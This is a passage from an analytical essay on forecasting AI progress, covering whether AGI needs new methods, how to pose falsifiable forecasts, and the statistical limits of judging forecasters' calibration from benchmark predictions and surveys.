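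This depends on one advance being enough. If general intelligence needs two, and researchers can start looking for the second only after finding the first, the chance of finding both within ten years is about 20%, assuming the same formula applies to each wait. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years if current methods are sufficient. A shortfall that raises the probability that new methods are needed from 40% to 64% then lowers the overall chance of AGI within ten years from 63% to 59% if the new methods would take one advance, and from 50% to 38% if they would take two. These figures assume that AGI arrives as soon as researchers find the last advance.

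The opposing view is that the success of language models is the only good reason to expect AGI soon. On this view, if they stall, people should return to the much longer timelines they had before, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for generations without discovering how it learns so efficiently. Ruthenis has doubts about language models, but his view is closer to Alexander's. In 2025 he guessed that few insights remained and that finding them would take 5 to 15 years.

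Dwarkesh Patel changed his timelines in 2026 without giving up his main criticism of the models. He had earlier estimated a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. At the start of 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that he changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check and thinking about what it meant for AI research. He also cites METR's finding that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic.

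Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. He still thought it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His new date is compatible with this view if AI that lacks the missing methods can do enough research to find them. The date is therefore not evidence that he has rejected the claim that new methods are needed.

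### Long timelines despite fast benchmarks

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is confident that technical progress will be rapid but expects full automation much later. In an April 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), he and Besiroglu compared AI to the industrial revolution, which involved more horsepower but also new developments in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people to cities. They expected very intelligent AI to be one of many changes needed before the economy is transformed.

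*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, yet he expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

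If AI does both in 2027, Erdil will therefore have no reason to move the 2040 date. The result would favour Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's only to the extent that Kokotajlo had considered it more likely. Their views do differ on the intelligence explosion. If it happens before 2029, that will favour Kokotajlo's view by a ratio of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6.

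Erdil's view also adds a third explanation for some shortfalls. If AI has automated far fewer jobs by 2030 than someone expected, the methods might be inadequate, as the new-methods claim implies, or they might be adequate while businesses, laws and supply chains take decades to adapt. A count of automated jobs would not show which explanation is right, so a much better test would be whether AI can do the work in a company willing to reorganise around it.

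### Defining a new method in advance

Even a clear benchmark result cannot test whether general intelligence needs new methods if people disagree about which methods are new, as they did about o3 and Astra.

The line between a new method and an improvement to an old one is hard to draw because progress usually comes from many separate advances. A commenter on *A Bear Case* cited a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contestants cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 innovations that affected almost every part of the model. Transformers also drew on earlier inventions, including the attention mechanism, which was about three years old. Ruthenis replied that nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, and that the winning technology often comes from a different line of research. But he had also written that the new approach to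 AI might be only "a slight tweak" to the design of language models, and if a slight tweak counts, almost any system that achieves AGI could prove him right.

Someone who extrapolates existing trends may not disagree with him. Mowshowitz points out that forecasts of continued progress already assume that researchers will discover new methods. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that AI insiders believed AGI needs several discoveries and expected them to come at the usual rate.

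If general intelligence is defined by a system's internal structure, no benchmark can refute the claim that a system lacks it, because benchmarks measure only behaviour. In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, Ruthenis imagined an enormous table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It would behave like a general intelligence, but he would not call it one, because its internal structure is wrong. He was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI in this sense, but he still gave about a 20% chance to outcomes in which they transform the world or destroy humanity.

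A version that could fail has to specify the methods as carefully as the task. The task should also be one on which the two sides expect different results. Another commenter on *A Bear Case* proposed a useful distinction. In some long projects, a capable newcomer could replace the person doing the work at any moment and continue after reading the notes. The commenter expected language models to manage these, but to struggle where the work depends on months of accumulated knowledge that exists nowhere on the internet. A forecast based on this distinction might read:

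> I give a 75% probability that, by 31 December 2030, no AI system built only with the listed methods will have replaced an experienced engineer for six months, on software it had never seen, and done the job at least as well. Independent evaluators with access to the company will judge the work and check the methods.

The list could include neural networks trained to predict text and images, further training by trial and error on set tasks, longer reasoning, and a harness with tools and written notes. It could exclude any change to the network's parameters once the job begins. This exclusion matters because many people think the main thing language models lack is the ability to learn on the job. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's article, Vladimir Nesov, thought that some form of further training might supply this ability without larger models. If that happened, the two sides could disagree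 about whether it was a refinement or a new method, unless they had settled the question beforehand. The exclusion would also rule out test-time training, which ARC-AGI contestants were already using in 2024, so anyone who considers that a current method would need to add it to the list.

| Result by the deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A system built with the listed methods does the job | The forecast was wrong, and current methods can do something its author thought they probably could not |
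| Only a system with an unlisted method does the job | The forecast was right, and the new method arrived by 2030 |
| No system does the job | The forecast was right, but the methods may still succeed later |

A person's credence in the forecast should depend on which methods are listed as current. Adding learning on the job to the list gives current methods more ways to succeed, so the same person might give the forecast 50% instead of 75%. The evaluators also need to see how the company trained the system, since the system's behaviour alone may not reveal whether an unlisted method was used.

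## How far the records show calibration

When a forecaster gives a 75% chance that AI will reach a benchmark milestone by 2030, readers would like to know how often that forecaster's earlier 75% forecasts came true. Almost nobody who forecasts AI benchmarks has a long enough record to show this, but several weaker checks are possible.

### Checks on a record

The most direct check is a calibration curve, which groups forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Each group needs dozens of forecasts before its share is reliable, and a bet or a yearly survey supplies only a handful.

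One can check the calibration of forecasts given as ranges by counting how many contain the result. The AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals on benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is very close to the target rate. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because the 684 intervals that Epoch AI counted concern only five results, and a different Cybench score could have turned dozens of hits into misses.

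Another check is the percentile of the forecast at which each result landed. In the long run, a calibrated forecaster's results are spread evenly over the percentiles. Jacob Steinhardt's two results for 2023 landed at the 41st and 66th percentiles. If anything, his distributions may have been too wide, because both results were near the middle. But a calibrated forecaster would have two independent results that close to the middle about 10% of the time.

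In the 2022 tournament, the probabilities that superforecasters gave to the four AI outcomes add up to 0.389, and the experts' add up to 0.985. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a chance of s⁴/24 of getting a sum of s or less, for s no more than 1. That is 0.1% for the superforecasters and 3.9% for the experts. If the four outcomes always landed at the same percentile, the chances would be 10% and 25%. How strongly these sums count against the forecasters' calibration therefore depends on how closely the outcomes are linked.

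A score also needs a baseline, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's rule of extending the current trend. The analyst has to set the baseline in advance, because a single new result can change a trend line completely, as Minerva's result did for MATH.

### How little a short record proves

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five independent tasks an 80% chance of success, and that is the true chance. All five succeed 33% of the time, exactly four 41% of the time, and three or fewer 26% of the time. If the forecaster is overconfident and the true chance is 60%, exactly four still succeed 26% of the time. Four successes, the result that best matches the forecasts, is therefore only 1.6 times as likely for the calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one.

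Measuring a frequency near 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 independent forecasts. Someone who makes five a year would need twelve years.

Misses are more informative than hits when the stated confidence is high, but they can also mislead. In 2022, the results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the Hypermind crowd's 90% intervals. A calibrated crowd would miss both 1 time in 100 if the results were independent, but 1 time in 10 if the misses always occurred together.

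Comparing two forecasters is also difficult. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates one forecaster who knows every true probability and others who make random errors. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Formal calibration tests have similar limits. In one set of simulations in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), the tests had little power with 50 forecasts and satisfactory power with 200, though in another set 50 were enough.

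Short contests can also reward exaggeration, which *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* calls strategic overconfidence. In the five-task example, someone who always says 100% gets a perfect Brier score if all five tasks happen, and so beats the honest forecaster 33% of the time. Honest forecasts have the best expected score but may not have the best chance of finishing first among hundreds of entrants, so the winner of a short contest may well be someone who exaggerated and got lucky.

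### Why benchmark results share causes

A better training method or a larger model usually raises scores on many benchmarks at once. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a public leaderboard from July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component, a weighted combination of the scores, accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. It cites an analysis in which a second component distinguishes models with strong coding but poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

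If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors.

| Correlation between errors | 5 benchmarks count as | 20 benchmarks count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of extra benchmarks in the same year can provide more information than two independent ones.

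Zhu's 0.79 is probably too high for judging whether forecast errors coincide, because it describes differences between models, some of which forecasters expect. They already knew that later models would generally score higher, and release date alone explains about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so the errors did not always go in the same direction. Forecasts on five benchmarks in one year therefore give more evidence about calibration than one forecast would, but probably less than five independent forecasts would.

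Asking forecasters about several years does not fully solve the problem. Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022 already exceeded the 31% that the Hypermind crowd had forecast for June 2024, so the 2024 miss was certain two years before its deadline and added little evidence.

### Forecasts whose date has not come

A forecast that spreads probability over dates can be partly scored before the milestone arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of arriving in 2026, 30% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 30% later or never. If 2026 ends without it, the partial log score is the logarithm of the probability given to everything after 2026, ln 0.8 = −0.22. If the milestone then arrives in 2027, the final score is ln 0.3 = −1.20. The final score cannot be higher than the partial score. A forecaster who had given 2026 only a 5% chance would be ahead at the end of that year, with a score of −0.05, but could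 fall behind later.

A single probability for a distant deadline can't be scored this way, and a tally taken before the deadline will include only milestones reached early. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 30% chance of happening within three years, with a constant monthly probability. After one year, about 11 will have happened and none will have missed its deadline. A tally of only the resolved forecasts would show that events given a 30% chance happened 11 times out of 11.

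Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. At each check before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. The effect also appeared in Metaculus data, where 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann proposes scoring only the questions whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding known results, or asking forecasters for distributions over dates. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias.

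Early arrivals made up only 1.7% of that sample, but they can dominate a short list of AI milestones. When Cotra scored her ten tasks for 2026 in mid-August, AI had clearly done two, and none of the others could yet count as a failure. The timing of her check also favored early arrivals, because she returned to the list after a burst of mathematical results seemed to have overtaken one of her forecasts.

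Bets have the same asymmetry. Someone who bets against a milestone can concede years early, as Matthew Barnett and Daniel Litt did, while someone who bets on it could usually still win until close to the deadline. A tally that counts concessions as results will therefore include sceptics' losses sooner than enthusiasts'.

### Which forecasts people publish and grade

Most of the misses in the eight cases were milestones reached earlier than forecast. In a collection of bold public statements, more of the misses would be forecasts that expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* lists someone who expected a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but the best score it found was 37.2%. Another person expected that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 while learning continuously, with effectively no limit on how much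 context it could use. That did not happen either. Neither the eight cases nor the public statements are a random sample of what people believed, so counting their misses cannot show whether people generally expected too much or too little.

A crowd's estimate may also combine answers given months apart, and some participants may have forgotten to update theirs, as Hypermind's possibly did in 2022. Part of the error then comes from inattention. But if people can revise until just before the deadline, their final forecasts will look excellent because the answer is almost known. A fair comparison therefore uses what everyone believed on the same day.

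### The 2016 survey's milestones

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to. In February 2023 an analyst graded the researchers' median forecasts for the first five and a half years, which allowed the extra year for a lab to do the work. The researchers had expected about 9 tasks to become feasible within those five and a half years. The analyst judged that AI had done 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

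| Experts' probability | Scored as | Tasks | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast. They therefore seem to have been about right on the overall pace.

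The experts were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI actually did, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 knew that share. *Calibeating* (2022) explains that a Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score is low when events given similar forecasts mostly have the same outcome. The experts' refinement score was 0.194, better than the 0.215 for a constant 31%, but their calibration error of 0.018 cancelled most of that advantage. The analyst's rounding does not explain the result, since drawing straight lines between the experts' stated points gives a slightly worse total of 0.22.

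The result also depends on disputed verdicts. Changing two of them, on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, had already moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The analyst decided that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks. Scott Alexander, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, treats the essay as one of the panel's most impressive successes, because the experts had expected it in about 2023. Yet counting it as done would worsen their Brier score to 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. Their median date was almost perfect, but it fell after the analyst's cutoff, and the scoring assigned them only a 10% probability that AI would write such an essay by then.

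Alexander also writes that the 352 experts missed only one of their 90% dates, the one for AI beating people at the video game Angry Birds. But only three of the 32 tasks had reached their 90% date by February 2023, so missing only one is not impressive. The miss may not reveal much about AI either, since no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt at the game.

The wording of a question can also change how well calibrated a forecaster appears. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within 10 years when the organisers asked for a date, but 27.5% when they set a 10-year deadline and asked for the probability. If AI writes such a song within the 10 years, the first forecast will score better than the second, though both came from the same panel.

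The group's second survey, in 2022, ended Alexander's admiration. Its respondents predicted that AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do.

### Nicholas Carlini's questions

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Readers could sign up for a reminder of their forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030.

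Overconfidence was detectable before any of the questions resolved. One question was about how highly the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, and participants gave ranges that they were 90% certain contained the answer. Carlini (2025) found in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that any possible answer would fall outside at least half of these ranges, even though participants could have entered 0 to 100. At least half of them were therefore going to be wrong.

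One such question would not prove that the group was miscalibrated, because better results on other questions could make up for it. If a fifth of the questions had this problem, every range on the rest would have to contain the answer for the average to reach 90%. But Carlini saw overconfidence throughout the survey, among both people who expected AGI soon and people who thought language models would never be useful.

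Some participants were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. The wider range is much more likely to contain the answer, but it would help almost nobody make a decision.

### The eight cases compared

The table separates AI 2027 from Cotra's forecasts. It leaves out ARC-AGI because few claims about that benchmark had both a probability and a deadline.

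| Case | Horizon | Form of forecast | Direction of miss | Resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months to almost 4 years | Distributions over scores | Early arrivals on MATH and MMLU, one mild shortfall | At least 6 of 16 |
| XPT, 2022 | 2 to 3 years for resolved questions | Probabilities and distributions | Early arrivals in AI, shortfalls in climate technology | 38 of 172, with four AI outcomes reported |
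| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Under 4 years, with a second bet to 2030 | Bets on two or more of seven milestones | Early arrival | One outcome, which decided both bets |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | Almost 4 years | Two people's probabilities for one event | Early arrival for both | 2, including Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem |
| AI Digest, 2025 | About 1 year | Best estimates, optional intervals and probabilities | Mixed on benchmarks, too low on revenue | 10 of 11 |
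| AI 2027 | 9 months for the graded part | Scenario with dated numbers | Shortfall in 2025, ahead on one measure by late 2026 | 15 numerical predictions |
| Cotra, 2026 | About 1 year | Probabilities for ten tasks, ranges for quantities | Early arrivals so far | None past its deadline |
| Marcus and Brundage | 3 years | Bet on eight of ten tasks | Not yet known | None |

The tests counted in the last column are not all independent. For example, seven of the 15 predictions from AI 2027 are about computing power, and MATH appears in three of the cases.

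Forecasts show less improvement over time when compared at similar horizons, because many of the later ones covered shorter periods. The Hypermind crowd's first forecasts, made about ten months ahead, were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points across four benchmarks, or 5.5 without MATH. The AI Digest medians, made about a year ahead, were off by an average of 10 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages.

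However, the AI Digest respondents had a harder task, because scores rose much further in 2025. A forecast of no change from the survey's original starting scores would have missed by 40 points on average, four times the respondents' error. On MATH in 2022, the Hypermind crowd missed by 38 points, almost as much as the 43 points by which a no-change forecast would have missed. This suggests that forecasting really improved, although many AI Digest respondents had the advantage of seeing o3's results before they answered.

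In forecasting MATH scores for June 2025, the Metaculus forecasters of July 2022 came much closer than the Hypermind crowd of 2021. The one-year-shorter horizon cannot plausibly explain most of that difference. The ceiling of 100% helped, but the later forecasters had also learned something important about MATH from Minerva's result. That result did not necessarily help with forecasts for other tests. The XPT participants could also have seen it, but they still gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a very low probability.

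The errors have also become less one-sided. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most benchmarks in 2025 and too low on METR's time horizon in 2026, while AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025. Errors in both directions could mean that forecasters have learned the right average pace or that they overcorrect for the previous year's results, and two years of forecasts are not enough to tell which.

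Evidence from other subjects is inconclusive. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few people have published scored forecasts for periods longer than about a year. Forecasters on the two platforms it examines tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which is the opposite of the usual error on AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022.

To separate improvement from shorter horizons, researchers need to hold one of them fixed. AI Digest's yearly surveys keep the horizon at about twelve months, so the results for 2026 can be compared directly with those for 2025. Carlini's questions vary the horizon instead, since the same people answered at the same time about both 2027 and 2030. If their ranges contain far fewer of the results for 2030 than for 2027, that will be evidence that accuracy a year or two ahead is a poor guide to accuracy five years ahead.
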